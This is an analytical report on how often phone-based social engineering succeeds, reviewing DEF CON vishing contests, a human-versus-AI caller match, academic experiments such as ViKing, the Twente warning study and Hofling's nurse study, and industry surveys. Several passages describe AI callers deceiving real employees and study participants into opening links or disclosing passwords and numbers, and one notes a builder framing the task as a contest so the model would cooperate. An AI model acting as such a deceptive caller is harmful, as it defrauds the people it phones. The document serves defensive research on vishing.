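A drop that large is probably real, even if the company missed some attacks, but it is a drop in the number of successes, not in the success rate. T-Mobile did not publish how many impostors called or how many swaps it still grants them. Its figure for attempted intrusions, which rose 37% over a recent 12-month period, covers a different kind of activity and can't be used to calculate that rate. Some of the improvement may also be unrelated to customer service calls. T-Mobile gave nearly all its workers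 hardware security keys and reported over 99% fewer phishing thefts of employee logins. A criminal with a stolen login may not need to deceive a representative.

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the Princeton calls. All 50 callers in 2019 were impostors, so a repeat meant as a human baseline would also need genuine customers making the same request. These should include customers who have lost their phones, since Commsrisk points out that a code sent by text doesn't help them.

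## The DEF CON phone contests

The Princeton callers kept to one script and phoned each carrier ten times. At DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, contestants perform before an audience, inventing their own stories and phoning whomever they like at a real company. The conference hosted the first of these contests, Social Engineering Capture the Flag, in 2010. (Social engineering is manipulating people into giving away information or access.) New organizers have run a successor since 2022. In both contests, nearly every company whose staff answered the phone gave something away. This success rate of almost 100% counts companies rather than people, and most of what the staff gave away was minor, such as the name of the firm that delivers packages.

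### Three weeks of research, 25 minutes of calls

Social-Engineer's *The DEF CON 24 Social Engineering Capture the Flag Report* (2016) gives the fullest account of how the contest worked. Social-Engineer is the security firm whose test results AARP cited, and its noncommercial arm ran the contest. In 2016 the targets were 14 large companies in the information security business, including Cisco, IBM and Symantec. The organizers had asked companies to volunteer, but none did, and the organizers didn't warn the companies they picked.

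Applicants that year each sent in a 90-second video, and the organizers chose 14 people from more than 150. Many of them had never tried such a call before. The organizers assigned each contestant a company at random and gave them three weeks to research it, using only public sources and without visiting the company or contacting its staff. Contestants found photos of employees' badges and computer screens, and one employee had tweeted the password to an office wireless network. One contestant noticed that a company's dumpster stood next to the smoking area, and used this detail on the phone to find out who collected the trash.

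At the conference, she sat in a soundproof booth with a list of the phone numbers she had found. She told the organizers which number each employee's phone should display, so a call from Las Vegas could appear to come from another office of the same company. She could make as many calls as she liked in 25 minutes. Three judges listened and entered each success into a scoring program. The organizers wanted contestants to do well, so they gave early slots to those calling East Coast companies, whose offices close first.

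The 14 contestants completed 160 calls, or about 11 each. Even if everyone used the full 25 minutes, calls averaged little more than two minutes, compared with 48 minutes in the Princeton study. A contestant who reached a suspicious employee lost very little by hanging up and trying someone else.

### What the points measured

Contestants scored by capturing *flags*, which are specified pieces of information or actions. The 2016 list had about 30, with these among them:

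| Flag | Points if captured by phone |
|---|---|
| Who delivers the company's packages | 6 |
| Whether there is a cafeteria | 8 |
| Which web browser employees use | 10 |
| Which version of that browser | 16 |
| What type of badge opens the doors | 16 |
| Getting the employee to open a web address | 26 |

A fact a contestant had already found in her research earned half as much. She could also capture the same flag from several employees, so persuading three people to open the web address earned 78 points.

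We can't tell from the contestants' scores how many employees complied. The contestants scored 4,352 points on their calls, an average of 311 each. An employee who answered every question on the list and opened the web address would have earned a contestant only 276 points, but a contestant could also reach 312 by getting 12 people to open the address and learning nothing else. The average of 27 points per completed call could mean that every employee opened the address, or that most gave nothing and a few answered twenty questions.

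The contest scores are also a poor way to compare companies. The organizers ranked companies with lower scores as better performers, so a company could improve its ranking by not answering the phone. Two contestants captured no flags by phone because nobody answered. The ranking, with Symantec best and Comcast worst, also counted information the contestants had found online. Social-Engineer itself cautioned that the scores alone don't necessarily show that one company is less secure than another.

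### Who gave something away

In the first contest, 15 contestants made 135 calls to 15 companies, and 14 of the companies gave up at least one flag, according to Hadnagy, Aharoni and O'Gorman (2010), in *Social Engineering Capture the Flag Results*. Chris Hadnagy, the founder of Social-Engineer.org, said that week in Dark Reading's *Social Engineers Successfully Gather Info* that the contestant calling the fifteenth company had been unable to get anyone on the phone, and that the callers had succeeded at every company where they reached a human. According to the later report, the contestant did reach some employees at the fifteenth company, but they were too busy, rather than too suspicious, to answer questions.

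Hadnagy and colleagues also reported that employees opened a web address given to them by a contestant at 87% of the targeted companies, which matches 13 of the 15. Dark Reading reported that every employee who was given the address visited it, so contestants probably never asked anyone at the other two companies. The success rate was therefore 87% of companies or 100% of employees asked. The organizers didn't publish how many employees were asked, so there could have been 13 or 50.

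Only 11 employees, at seven companies, put up any resistance. The share of staff who resisted is uncertain, because it isn't clear how many of the 135 calls reached anybody. It would be 8% if each call reached one employee. Hadnagy and colleagues also defined resistance broadly, and much of it was impatience with a long survey. Contestants were hindered more often by employees who didn't know the answers than by employees who resisted. One employee didn't know which software she used, so she offered to go and look at her manager's computer.

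When an employee refused, the contestant called back and reached someone else. This worked every time, although at one company it took three refusals before an employee cooperated. Two workers at a large retailer turned a contestant away, one of them saying the questions sounded "fishy", and the audience applauded. The contestant then phoned another of the retailer's locations and got the answers.

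*Social Engineering Capture the Flag Results* (Hadnagy and O'Gorman, 2011) reported that all 14 target companies gave up flags in 2011 and that only three employees resisted. The same summary lists four companies that resisted, which is hard to reconcile with three employees. Hadnagy and O'Gorman also wrote that none of the employees who resisted hung up, but in Dark Reading's *Major Companies 'Fail' Social Engineering Test*, Hadnagy described a shop worker who did. These inconsistencies would hardly matter in a demonstration, but they make it unwise to rely on a count as small as three.

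Everyone a contestant asked to visit a web address that year tried to, although filtering software blocked a couple of them. One woman told the caller she wasn't allowed to open the link, then tried it anyway. She resembles the IRS employees who changed their passwords even after failing to find the caller in their address book.

### Were call center workers easier than shop staff?

The organizers, Hadnagy and O'Gorman, wrote that companies with large call centers seemed the weakest in 2011 and that shop staff were the most cautious. They inferred that security training was rarer and less effective in customer service than in shops.

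There is very little evidence for this. The clearest comparison is between two phone companies, AT&T, which did well, and Verizon, which did badly. One contestant phoned AT&T's shops and another phoned Verizon's customer support line, so the companies, callers and stories differed as well as the type of workplace. AT&T's employees also said they had security training every month, which could explain their caution wherever they worked. Hadnagy warned against reading much into Oracle's poor score because it came from "one caller calling one person in one Oracle location," and the same warning applies to this comparison.

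His explanations don't fit together well either. In AFP's *No patch for human stupidity* (2011), he suggested that shop staff might be harder to fool because they are more used to dealing with customers. But when the airlines' call centers did badly, he told Dark Reading that this was somewhat surprising, since call center workers deal with customers all day. He blamed high staff turnover, which discourages companies from paying for training. The pattern reversed in the 2012 contest, where two retailers, Walmart and Target, fared worst, according to Dark Reading.

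Contestants favored call centers, and most of the successful calls in 2010 went to them. One reason is that call centers answer the phone, and each contestant had only 25 minutes.

Even a solid finding about these calls would be weak evidence about caller authentication. The contestants mostly asked about things like browsers and cafeterias, which call centers don't protect with an identity check, whereas the Princeton study tested the check itself. A phone representative who always demands a PIN before changing an account might still tell a friendly customer which browser she uses.

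### Why a contest is not a measurement

Some of the rules made the contestants' task easier than a criminal's. They could not ask for passwords, credit card numbers or Social Security numbers, so employees only had to reveal facts that seemed harmless. Contestants also chose whom to call and could give up on anyone who seemed wary.

Other rules made the task harder. Contestants could not threaten or frighten anyone, and in 2010 they could not pose as police or government officials. In 2016 the judges interrupted a call that they thought had caused extreme fear, and told the contestant to phone the employee back and put things right. Criminals use fear freely and aren't held to the contestants' 25-minute limit. Because some rules made the task easier and others made it harder, the results are neither an upper nor a lower bound on how often real attacks succeed.

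The organizers also excluded government, education, health care and finance as targets. The results therefore don't cover banks, where accepting an impostor can be especially costly.

Nobody can now reconstruct a success rate from the calls, because the organizers counted how often contestants captured each flag but not how often they asked for it. The organizers also banned recordings, since Nevada law requires both parties to consent and asking for consent would have exposed the caller. They kept no record of employees' names. The judges could hear the answers, but the organizers describe no step for checking whether they were true.

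The organizers acknowledged most of this. Hadnagy and colleagues wrote that their figures on companies' software were "obviously not a statistical sample" of corporate America. In 2016 Social-Engineer ruled out statistical comparisons between years because the contestants, companies and numbers of calls kept changing. It still concluded that companies were doing a relatively poor job and recommended training and penetration tests. The firm has a commercial interest in that advice because it makes such calls as a business. According to its *2024 State of Vishing Report* (2024), it has made more than 100,000 of them.

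The contests are good evidence of how a company fares against a caller who keeps trying. An amateur with a few weeks of preparation usually needed no more than 25 minutes to find somebody at a large company who would answer questions or open a strange web page. The equivalent test for AI agents taking these calls would be whether any of a dozen attempts succeeded, which is much harsher than measuring how often a single attempt does.

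Some employees defended well against the 2016 calls. One looked for the caller's name in the staff directory, didn't find it, and refused to say anything more, which is what the IRS employees should have done. Another looked up the caller's supposed employer and found that it was fake. At one target, somebody realized what was happening, and the company warned all its staff about the DEF CON callers.

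### The successor contest

Stephanie Carruthers, the IBM tester who says her team always gets its password reset, took over the contest with her spouse JC Carruthers, who heads a security firm. McKay reports in *DEF CON's 'vishing' competition shows off social engineering tricks* that 2024 was their third year in charge. They kept the booth, the research and most of the bans. They never tell the companies about the calls, to protect the employees who answered. Fourteen teams took part in 2024, and Carruthers told Kosinski that every one met at least some of its objectives, which is again a result per company.

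Eleven teams competed in 2025, with 22 minutes each. Stefan Wintermeyer watched them for the German technology publisher heise and described the calls in *Vishing: How to successfully attack even large companies by telephone*. One contestant called a fast food chain whose staff refer to branches by number, and introduced herself as the assistant manager of a numbered branch that had run out of cheese. Another found photos of employee badges on Instagram and used a valid employee number to get through the company's automated phone menu. The invented caller in the Oakes example exploited the same weakness to reset a password.

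In 2025, contestants sent employees to a test page that showed a joke error message, which the employees then had to read out. This is better evidence than a spoken answer because the judges could tell that the employee had opened the page.

Wintermeyer estimated that around 30% of calls quickly came to nothing and described the other 70% as valuable. This is the closest any account of the contests comes to a success rate per call. However, it is one spectator's impression, and he didn't define a valuable call, which might have yielded little more than the name of a browser.

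### Humans against an AI caller

In August 2024, the organizers held a contest between people and an AI caller. They named it the John Henry Competition, after the folk hero who beat a steam drill. Stephanie and JC Carruthers were the human team. Perry Carpenter, who works for the security training company KnowBe4, had built the AI caller with Lisa Flynn, a human systems engineer. Each side had 22 minutes to phone real employees. Carpenter published the scores in *[PROVED] Unsuspecting Call Recipients Are Super Vulnerable to AI Vishing* (2024).

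| | Objectives met | Points | Points per objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 12 | 1,500 | 125 |
| AI caller | 17 | 1,450 | 85 |

The humans won because they went for more valuable objectives. Carpenter credited their pretext, which let them ask for these at the start of the call, while the AI worked up from easier questions. One more objective of average value would have put the AI ahead. A single match this close can't show which side was better, especially since who picks up the phone is a matter of luck.

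Carpenter's account doesn't give the number of people each side called, so neither score can be converted into a success rate. The scores also can't be compared with those from 2016, because 12 objectives would have earned at most 312 points on the older scale.

The match is more convincing as a demonstration that AI callers work. Carruthers had expected the AI to fumble or ask strange questions, but she told Kosinski that it did "fantastic", changing its voice and tactics between calls and persuading people to visit websites. Carpenter reported that none of the people it called showed any hesitation. He had a stake in the result, but Carruthers, his opponent, gave much the same account. He built the caller from commercial services that each cost no more than $20 a month. In about 1,500 words of instructions, he told the language model that it was taking part in a contest, so he didn't need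 to trick it into cooperating.

Human employees answered the calls in the match, so it doesn't show how an AI agent would respond to an impostor. The same is true of experiments with AI callers, such as the one in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024), in which the AI got sensitive information from 124 of 240 participants.

In 2025 the organizers added a contest in which only AI systems made the calls. Five teams took part. They could monitor their callers from the booth but could not speak, according to DirectDefense's *Hacking the Human Voice*, the winning team's own account. The team's caller, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o model, got a person to open a web address and read back an error code. Wintermeyer also saw weaker performances. Many callers took several seconds to reply, so some teams had them apologize at the start for a bad internet phone line. One caller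 insulted an employee, and others kept repeating the same question.

The contest returned in August 2026. CovertSwarm's *What the Swarm brought home from DEF CON 34* (2026), by a security firm that had entered a team, reported that simple, urgent stories worked better than elaborate ones. OneSource's *What DEF CON 34's social engineering challenge revealed about trust*, a spectator's account on a company blog, described callers who posed as auditors, new employees and business partners. Neither account gives scores. The spectator was struck most by how much people wanted to help. Some employees told the caller about their security training, said they weren't supposed to give out sensitive information, and then described what staff should do when a laptop is stolen.

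## Controlled experiments on who complies and why

At DEF CON, each contestant had a different voice, story and target, so the results can't show which of these made an employee talk. In a controlled experiment, the researcher can keep most of the call the same, change one condition and record what each person does. Only a few researchers have done this by phone, mostly with small groups, but their work comes closest to explaining why some people comply and others refuse.

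### Calls from colleagues at a bank

The bank test in *A Framework for Predicting Phishing Websites using Neural Networks* recorded individual outcomes but didn't vary anything. Of the 50 employees, 16 gave the callers full login details for their personal accounts. The callers were female colleagues, and Tu's team points out that the employees already knew them. Tu's team credits the test to Maher Aburrous and colleagues, whose work the 2011 paper cites, so both papers are probably describing the same test.

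The caller was honest about who she was and lied only about why she wanted the login. She might say she was checking the account's privileges or its connection to the web server. Caller authentication would not have stopped her, because she could have given a genuine employee number. The 32% success rate measures how readily people tell a colleague a secret, and a stranger might have succeeded much less often.

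The callers also had several chances with each employee, phoning three or four times and making friendly conversation first. That works out to 16 full logins from 150 to 200 calls, or 8% to 11% per call.

The paper doesn't mention any check that the logins worked. In a companion test, 120 employees received an email warning that their accounts were at risk, with a link to a fake login page. Fifty-two complied, 28 entered false details and 40 didn't respond, so about a third of those who responded lied. If the 16 employees on the phone lied as often, only about ten of them gave away a working login. The true number is probably higher, since lying to a colleague is harder than entering false details on a web page.

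### A warning that worked for a week

In *Telephone-based social engineering attacks* (2016), Bullée, Montoya and colleagues had strangers call 48 researchers, from doctoral students to associate professors, in one building at the University of Twente in the Netherlands. They varied whether the researchers had received a warning.

Four undergraduates made the calls from a single script. The caller said that a malicious program was making the employee's computer send spam, and that he had already helped three other people that morning. He asked the employee to open a website, enter their employee number, download a file and run it. At the end, the employee had to read out a completion code so the researchers could verify that the employee had complied.

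Before the calls, departmental secretaries, who didn't know about the experiment, emailed some of the staff a leaflet on how scammers operate and what to do about them. The secretaries also handed out card holders printed with "Beware of scams. Verify all requests. Report all incidents." The plan was to warn a third of the staff two weeks before the calls, a third one week before, and the rest not at all. All the calls took place on one ordinary Monday.

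| Warning the employee remembered | Ran the software | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 of 26 | 46% |
| One week earlier | 1 of 11 | 9% |
| Two weeks earlier | 6 of 11 | 55% |

Bullée and colleagues concluded that awareness campaigns reduce vulnerability only in the short term. That would fit the tax office's low result in December 2004, which came within weeks of an awareness campaign.

The evidence is weaker than the percentages make it look, because each warned group had only 11 people. If timing and warnings made no difference, the chance of gaps as large as those between the one-week group and the other two would be 2% to 3% by the researchers' statistical test. Fisher's exact test, which is more reliable for small samples, puts the chance at about 6% for each gap. The secretaries also warned whole departments at a time, so a department head who mentioned the leaflet in a meeting could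 have made several of the 11 more careful at once.

After each call, the researchers asked whether the employee remembered the warning and counted anyone who didn't as unwarned, so the groups differ somewhat from the ones they planned. This probably explains why the unwarned group is so large. If the three planned groups were the same size, about ten of the 26 people in the unwarned group had been sent a warning and forgotten it. People who remember a security leaflet may be more careful to begin with, so this sorting could make the warning look more effective than it was.

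Forgetting can't explain the results in the two-week group, though, because those 11 people also remembered the warning and more than half of them still ran the software. Bullée and colleagues suggest that the leaflet may have been too abstract to come to mind during a call, or that staff thought scams happened to other people. Either way, it is easier to remember a warning when a researcher asks about it than to apply it during a call from a friendly technician.

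University of Twente's *UT researcher attacks colleagues* (2017), a summary of Bullée's doctoral thesis, reports that 17% of informed staff installed the software, compared with 40% of uninformed staff. In the 2016 paper, 7 of the 22 people who remembered a warning (32%) installed it. The thesis may have included more calls or grouped people differently, but the warning helped in both the thesis and the paper.

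A warning also reduced compliance in a face-to-face experiment at the same university. Bullee, Montoya and colleagues, in *The persuasion and security awareness experiment*, sent 31 people to the offices of 118 employees to ask for their office keys. According to the university's summary, 37% of the staff who had been warned still gave a stranger their keys, compared with 59% of the others.

In its summary, the university recommends repeating the message to keep people alert. Bullée wrote in *Psychological manipulation*, an article for CREST, a British research center on security threats, that a single round of training is not enough, but that merely repeating the same message is ineffective too. The phone experiment tested only one round, so it can't show how often a company should repeat its warnings or how much it should vary them.

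### Whose name the caller used

Tu and colleagues varied the call rather than the staff's training. They randomly assigned 3,000 university phones to ten versions of a recorded scam, with 300 phones per version. In the standard version, a synthetic male voice with an American accent called from a Washington number, claimed to be the IRS, and threatened a tax lawsuit. Other versions changed one or more of these features.

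The table counts people as "possibly tricked" if they pressed a key when asked for part of their Social Security number and didn't later say they had seen through the scam. The last column shows whether the difference was still statistically significant after the researchers corrected for seven comparisons.

| Comparison | Possibly tricked | Significant |
|---|---|---|
| IRS / university department | 3 / 39 of 600 | Yes |
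| Washington number / toll-free number | 2 / 12 of 300 | Yes |
| Male voice / female voice | 2 / 10 of 300 | No |
| No caller name / department's name displayed | 21 / 31 of 300 | No |
| Synthetic voice / human voice | 2 / 6 of 300 | No |
| Indian accent / American accent | 3 / 6 of 300 | No |
| Reward / threat | 19 / 23 of 600 | No |

By far the biggest difference was between the organizations that callers claimed to represent. Messages about pay or a bonus that claimed to come from a university department tricked thirteen times as many people as messages that claimed to come from the IRS. The university messages also came from a local number, but that explains only part of the gap, because an IRS message from a local number tricked 6 people while the matching university message about withheld pay tricked 21. The rest comes from the claimed organization or the story, which the researchers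 couldn't separate because a university department has no reason to threaten a tax lawsuit.

The university's human resources office objected to the use of its name, so the researchers invented a department called the "W-2 Administration", after the US form that reports an employee's pay. The name sounded enough like part of the employer to convince some people.

According to the paper's abstract, spoofed caller ID was a key factor in the scam's success, but the results don't establish this. When phones displayed the department's name, 31 people fell for the message, compared with 21 when they displayed only a number. That difference could easily be due to chance, although the data are also compatible with the name doubling the success rate. The phone office had created the directory entry for the test, so the experiment didn't imitate a contact the recipient already knew. The difference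 between the toll-free number and the Washington number is better evidence that caller ID matters, but only 14 people fell for those two versions.

Three people said they had believed the message partly because they thought the call came from the university, but the caller ID showed only a local number.

Of the 14 people who recorded a reason for doubting an IRS version, ten said that the IRS wouldn't make such a call. News reports and the agency itself had publicized this scam widely. Those warnings were more specific than the Twente leaflet because they identified a particular story as false. They didn't protect people from a different story, and few of these people are likely to have heard a warning about fake payroll departments. Fourteen volunteers are a small, self-selected group, but their answers fit the large difference in success rates.

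### A doctor's order by telephone

An employee who believes a caller still has to decide whether to comply. Charles Hofling and colleagues tested this in 1966 by having a stranger phone nurses and claim to be a doctor. Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* describes the method in detail.

A man phoned 22 nurses on night duty at a psychiatric hospital. He introduced himself as Dr. Smith from the psychiatry department, whom none of them had met, and asked each nurse to look in the medicine cabinet for a drug called Astroten. He then told her to give a patient 20 mg, although the label gave a maximum daily dose of 10 mg. He said he was in a hurry and would sign the form when he arrived in about ten minutes. The drug was a harmless placebo, and a hidden observer stopped each nurse before she reached the patient.

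Twenty-one of the 22 nurses went to give the dose, even though the hospital didn't allow medication orders by phone and the drug wasn't on the ward's approved list. Only one nurse questioned who Dr. Smith was and why he was on the ward. Afterwards, about half of those who complied said they hadn't noticed that the dose was too high, and the rest had assumed that a doctor's dose must be safe. They also said that doctors often gave orders by phone and got annoyed when nurses refused.

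In 1977, Rank and Jacobson repeated the experiment with 18 nurses but changed three conditions at once, and only two of the nurses prepared to give the overdose.

| | Hofling and colleagues, 1966 | Rank and Jacobson, 1977 |
|---|---|---|
| Name the caller gave | A doctor the nurses had never met | A real doctor they knew |
| Drug | Astroten, which didn't exist | Valium, a familiar drug |
| Colleagues | Nobody available to ask | Nurses free to consult others |
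| Complied | 21 of 22 (95%) | 2 of 18 (11%) |

The chance to ask a colleague may well have reduced compliance, but as Simply Psychology notes, the experiment can't show that it did, because any of the three changes could have made the difference. Nurses' attitudes toward doctors may also have changed in the 11 years between the experiments.

The nurses' familiarity with the drug is at least as good an explanation. About half of Hofling's compliant nurses had missed the dose on the label, and a nurse who gives Valium every week would recognize an overdose without reading the label. The doctor's name could have raised or lowered compliance, because a known name makes an order more believable but also lets a nurse compare the caller's voice and habits with the real doctor's.

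Having colleagues to consult doesn't always stop people from following a bad order. Simply Psychology also describes a 2020 study by Delaloye and colleagues, in which 48 hospital teams treated a simulated child patient. An actor playing a senior doctor ordered the wrong drug, and 24 of the teams followed the order. Team members could consult one another, but that helped only if somebody spoke up and the others listened. Having someone to consult also didn't help the IRS employees whose managers told them to change their passwords.

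The hospital experiments differ from the Oakes call. The technician should give the real Martin Oakes a new password if he asks for one, so the right response depends on who is calling. A nurse should refuse an overdose even if the caller really is a doctor. Hofling's result is therefore strong evidence that people obey a claimed authority without judging the order, but weaker evidence that they can't recognize an impostor. A help desk technician usually has no warning like the label on the bottle, because an impostor's request for a reset looks the same as a genuine one.

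### Telling people what to protect

*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* reported that an AI caller, ViKing, got sensitive information from 124 of 240 people. The researchers also varied what they told people to protect. That comparison is more useful now than the caller's success rate, because ViKing ran on GPT-4 Turbo, which newer models have long since overtaken, and often paused for two seconds before replying.

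The researchers recruited participants online and paid them to play the secretary of an invented company. Each participant had a sheet of public and sensitive information about the company and took three calls from ViKing. Two of the calls had honest purposes, such as delivering a package. In the third, ViKing posed as the head of a partner company, an IT support specialist or someone from human resources, and tried to get the chief executive's direct phone number, the secretary's password or the secretary's Social Security number, all of which were made up.

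The researchers ran the experiment in four waves of 60 people, with stronger instructions each time. They published the number of failed calls for each target, and the successes below are calculated from those numbers.

| Wave | Instructions | Disclosed, of 60 | Chief executive's number, of 20 | Social Security number, of 20 | Password, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Be professional | 46 (77%) | 18 | 14 | 14 |
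| 2 | Don't give sensitive information to unknown callers | 35 (58%) | 17 | 10 | 8 |
| 3 | The same, with examples of sensitive information | 23 (38%) | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| 4 | Take care, because callers have deceived the company before | 20 (33%) | 6 | 8 | 6 |

The general instruction in wave 2 cut password disclosures from 14 to 8 but hardly affected disclosures of the phone number. Almost everyone knows that a password is secret, but whether the boss's direct line is secret depends on the company, and a secretary might reasonably think that passing it on is part of the job. When the researchers listed direct phone numbers among their examples in wave 3, disclosures of the number fell from 17 to 8. With only 20 people in each cell, these figures are rough, but they suggest that a list of what to protect works better than a request to be careful, especially for information that doesn't look sensitive.

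The fourth wave's story about earlier attacks added little, since the drop from 23 to 20 could easily be due to chance. The researchers ran the waves one after another instead of assigning people to them at random, so the later participants may have differed from the earlier ones. But such differences are unlikely to have produced so large and steady a decline.

Of the 116 participants who didn't disclose the information, 48 put the caller off by offering to transfer the call to a colleague or suggesting an email to the company's general address. They did this without accusing the caller of lying or having to decide whether the caller was honest. Real staff could do the same if their employer gave them somewhere to send such callers.

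Stronger instructions also led some participants to refuse honest callers. In the later waves, these participants said they weren't authorized to share the company's financial information, even though it was public. This is rare evidence of false refusals, which tests with only impostor calls can't detect. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* doesn't report how many there were, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from better judgment and how much from a general reluctance to answer.

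### Playing a role and answering for real

None of ViKing's participants could lose a job or harm a real employer by answering, so they may have disclosed more than they would have at work. One worked for an IT company that never gave out its chief executive's direct number on the phone. Playing a helpful secretary apparently outweighed that professional habit, because this person gave ViKing the number and later wrote, "I wasn't sure I did the right thing."

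Other features of the role play probably made people more careful than real staff. They knew they were in a study, and they had heard their instructions only minutes before the calls. The Twente researchers phoned people one or two weeks after the warning, while they were busy with their own work. A third of the ViKing participants given the strongest instructions still disclosed the information, so an annual training course may not protect staff well.

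*An Analysis of the Impact of Psychological Factors and Techniques* (Omer and Pöhn, posted August 2026) reports a much lower success rate for vishing, 6.6%. Its rates for phishing emails were 48.3% for ordinary ones and 53.3% for those that addressed the recipient by name. The participants were twelve people in Munich, with a median age of 22.5, who sat in a laboratory with a tablet and imagined they were named Max Mustermann, the German equivalent of John Doe. They received no calls. They looked at screenshots and listened to synthetic-voice recordings, and after each one they answered the question "Would you respond to the message/call?"

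Each participant heard five recordings, and four of the 60 answers were yes. The 6.6% is the share of answers in which a participant expected to respond to a call, which could have meant just asking who was speaking. Participants had no chance to disclose anything.

The recordings were also poor examples of vishing. Omer and Pöhn kept the content the same in each medium to compare the types of attack fairly, so the calls were messages about an attached financial report, a shared folder or a Black Friday deal. Several participants objected that such things should come by email. A recording can't respond to that objection, whereas a live caller can change the subject, offer help or call back. The study's finding that a spoken email is unconvincing is therefore not evidence that phone calls are a weak form of attack.

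Hofling's team had already found reason to distrust what people say they would do. They described the Astroten call to 33 nurses and student nurses at another hospital and asked how they would respond. Thirty-one said they would refuse the order, but 21 of the 22 nurses who received the call had gone to carry it out. Most of the 33 were students, but that can hardly explain such a large gap. People who are asked to imagine a suspicious call already know that there is something to suspect.

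ViKing's role play was more realistic than a questionnaire, because participants had to respond to a caller in conversation, but less realistic than a real deception. It is reasonable evidence that clear instructions help. However, its figures of 33% and 77% are no better than Omer and Pöhn's 6.6% as estimates of what real secretaries would do.

### Which effects are well supported

Warnings seem to reduce compliance, since they did so in both Twente experiments and the role play. How long the effect lasts is much less certain. Some fading within weeks is plausible, but the finding that the benefit had vanished after two weeks rests on 11 people, and a larger experiment could easily find a different duration.

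The evidence for explicit instructions comes from more people, 240 in all, but it is less realistic because they were playing a role. Staff would probably benefit most from instructions they can see during the call, such as an on-screen list of what never to give out. An AI agent can receive its instructions again with every conversation, so it doesn't have to remember a leaflet.

A scam is more convincing when it involves a familiar organization. People trusted a colleague at the bank and a department that sounded like part of their own university. The evidence for this effect is good, because Tu and colleagues assigned the versions of the scam at random. A familiar request may also be easier to judge. People who knew about the IRS scam recognized it, and nurses who knew the drug mostly refused to give too much of it, but this evidence is only suggestive.

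Being able to consult others has the weakest support, though it is among the most common pieces of advice. None of these studies varied it on its own. The 1977 hospital study changed two other things at the same time, and half of the simulated hospital teams went wrong even though their members could consult each other. Consulting someone who can check the caller's identity, such as the help desk at its known number, should work better than asking a colleague who knows no more than the employee, but this has not been tested.

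Apart from the participants who played secretaries in the ViKing experiment, none of the people in these experiments had the job of dealing with outside callers, and none worked at a help desk or call center with a procedure for verifying identity. The results are therefore a better guide to what changes people's behavior than to how often trained phone staff would fail.

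## Penetration tests, simulations and breach surveys

Security firms are paid to test working help desks and call centers by phone, so they probably hold more evidence about trained phone staff than all the academic experiments combined. They publish very little of it with the number of calls made. Two figures from annual industry reports circulate instead. Verizon, the US telecom company, gives a click rate of about 2% for phone-based simulations, based on only 35 campaigns. Mandiant, Google's incident response business, attributes 11% of break-ins to voice phishing, which doesn't show how often such calls succeed.

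### How a commercial phone test works

If the insurance company in the Oakes example had hired the man who phoned its help desk, someone with authority over the help desk would first have signed a letter permitting the calls, because making them without permission could be a crime. Such a letter usually covers which numbers the testers may phone, which stories they must avoid, whether they may record, and whom to contact if something goes wrong. Few people at the company would know about the test, since technicians who expect one are on their guard.

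The tester would then research the company from public sources, much as contestants do at DEF CON, and find the photo of Oakes's badge. Some clients hand over a staff list to save time and money, but the result then applies to an attacker who already has the list.

The calls come in stages. The tester might first phone reception and learn what the company calls its help desk software. Next he might phone the help desk as a new employee and ask what he would need if he ever forgot his password. Then he would call as Oakes, with the employee number ready. Scattered Spider works the same way.

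The client and the tester agree beforehand when the test should stop. Here the tester would probably stop once he had the new password, without opening Oakes's email, and tell his contact so that Oakes could log in again. He would also end a call if it was distressing an employee, and might have to end the whole test if the security team noticed him.

For each call, the tester's report to the client would describe the story he told, what the employee did, and which check failed or never took place. A careful tester leaves out employees' names so that managers fix the procedure and don't just punish the person who took the call. The client has little use for the percentage of calls that succeeded, because one wrongly reset account may be enough for a breach.

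For that reason, penetration tests are a poor source of success rates even when the tester logs every call. The call to reception and the call to the help desk, in which the tester posed as a new employee, both worked, but they were made to prepare for the call about Oakes. A tester could report the same calls as three successes in three calls or as one success in one campaign.

The rule for when a tester stops calling can also distort the success rate. Suppose each call has a 20% chance of success, and the tester moves on to the next client after his first success. Over many clients he makes about five calls per success, so dividing all his successes by all his calls gives the correct 20%. If he instead averages the success rates for each client, he gets about 40%, because every client where the first call worked counts as 100%.

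A simulation is closer to a measurement, because every employee gets the same attack and software records what each one does. According to Help Net Security, Keepnet, a firm that has run voice and text simulations since 2022, sells both kinds of test. Its automated simulations go to clients' employees in general, while its live callers test help desks and employees the client considers high-risk.

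### What the testing firms publish

A firm's figure can serve as a human baseline only if it comes with the number of calls, the jobs of the people called and the outcome that counted as success. Figures with all three are hard to find, and the claims by Carruthers's IBM team and by Social-Engineer each lack at least one.

Keepnet's announcement in Help Net Security reports that in many cases in its tests, the help desk senses that something is off, but the caller keeps the conversation moving so fast that verification never starts. This is plausible, but "many cases" could mean a tenth of the calls or most of them. Keepnet also suggests a better measure than clicks, which is how far a conversation got before the employee verified the caller, but it published no results on that measure.

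### Verizon's 2%

Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), the full edition of its annual Data Breach Investigations Report, gives a median click rate of 1.4% for simulated email campaigns and "closer to 2%" for simulated campaigns that Verizon calls phone-centric.

The phone-centric group includes text messages, voice calls and callback emails, which ask the reader to phone a number. Verizon gives no separate rate for calls. If most of the campaigns were text messages, the 2% would mostly describe how employees respond to links in texts. The median may not include callback emails, because Verizon labels the chart of these campaigns "non-Email".

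Verizon doesn't explain what counts as a click when the attack is a phone call. It could mean that the employee opened a link the caller sent, pressed a key or read out a code. Verizon's charts label the same quantity a "success rate", which doesn't clarify what was counted. An employee who told the caller her password without opening anything might be counted as a success or left out.

It is also unclear whether the 2% is a share of everyone called or only of those who answered. It could be a mix of both if the firms that supplied the data counted differently.

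There were 8,395 email campaigns and 35 phone campaigns. With the 35 phone campaigns ranked from lowest to highest, the median is the 18th. Even if these were a random sample, the median for all such campaigns could plausibly lie anywhere between the values for the 12th and the 24th, a range that may well include 1.4%. Verizon does not publish percentages for samples smaller than 30, and this one is only slightly above that limit. The company writes that it "struggled to find companies" running voice and text simulations, and hopes to have more data for the 2027 edition.

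Most retellings describe the difference between 1.4% and 2% as "40% higher", which is correct as a ratio but amounts to about six more clicks per 1,000 employees. Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), shortened it further to "Mobile social engineering success is up 40%", which sounds like a rise since the previous year. The report compares two kinds of simulation over the same period and shows no such trend. According to Keepnet, this was the first edition to include voice and text simulations at this scale.

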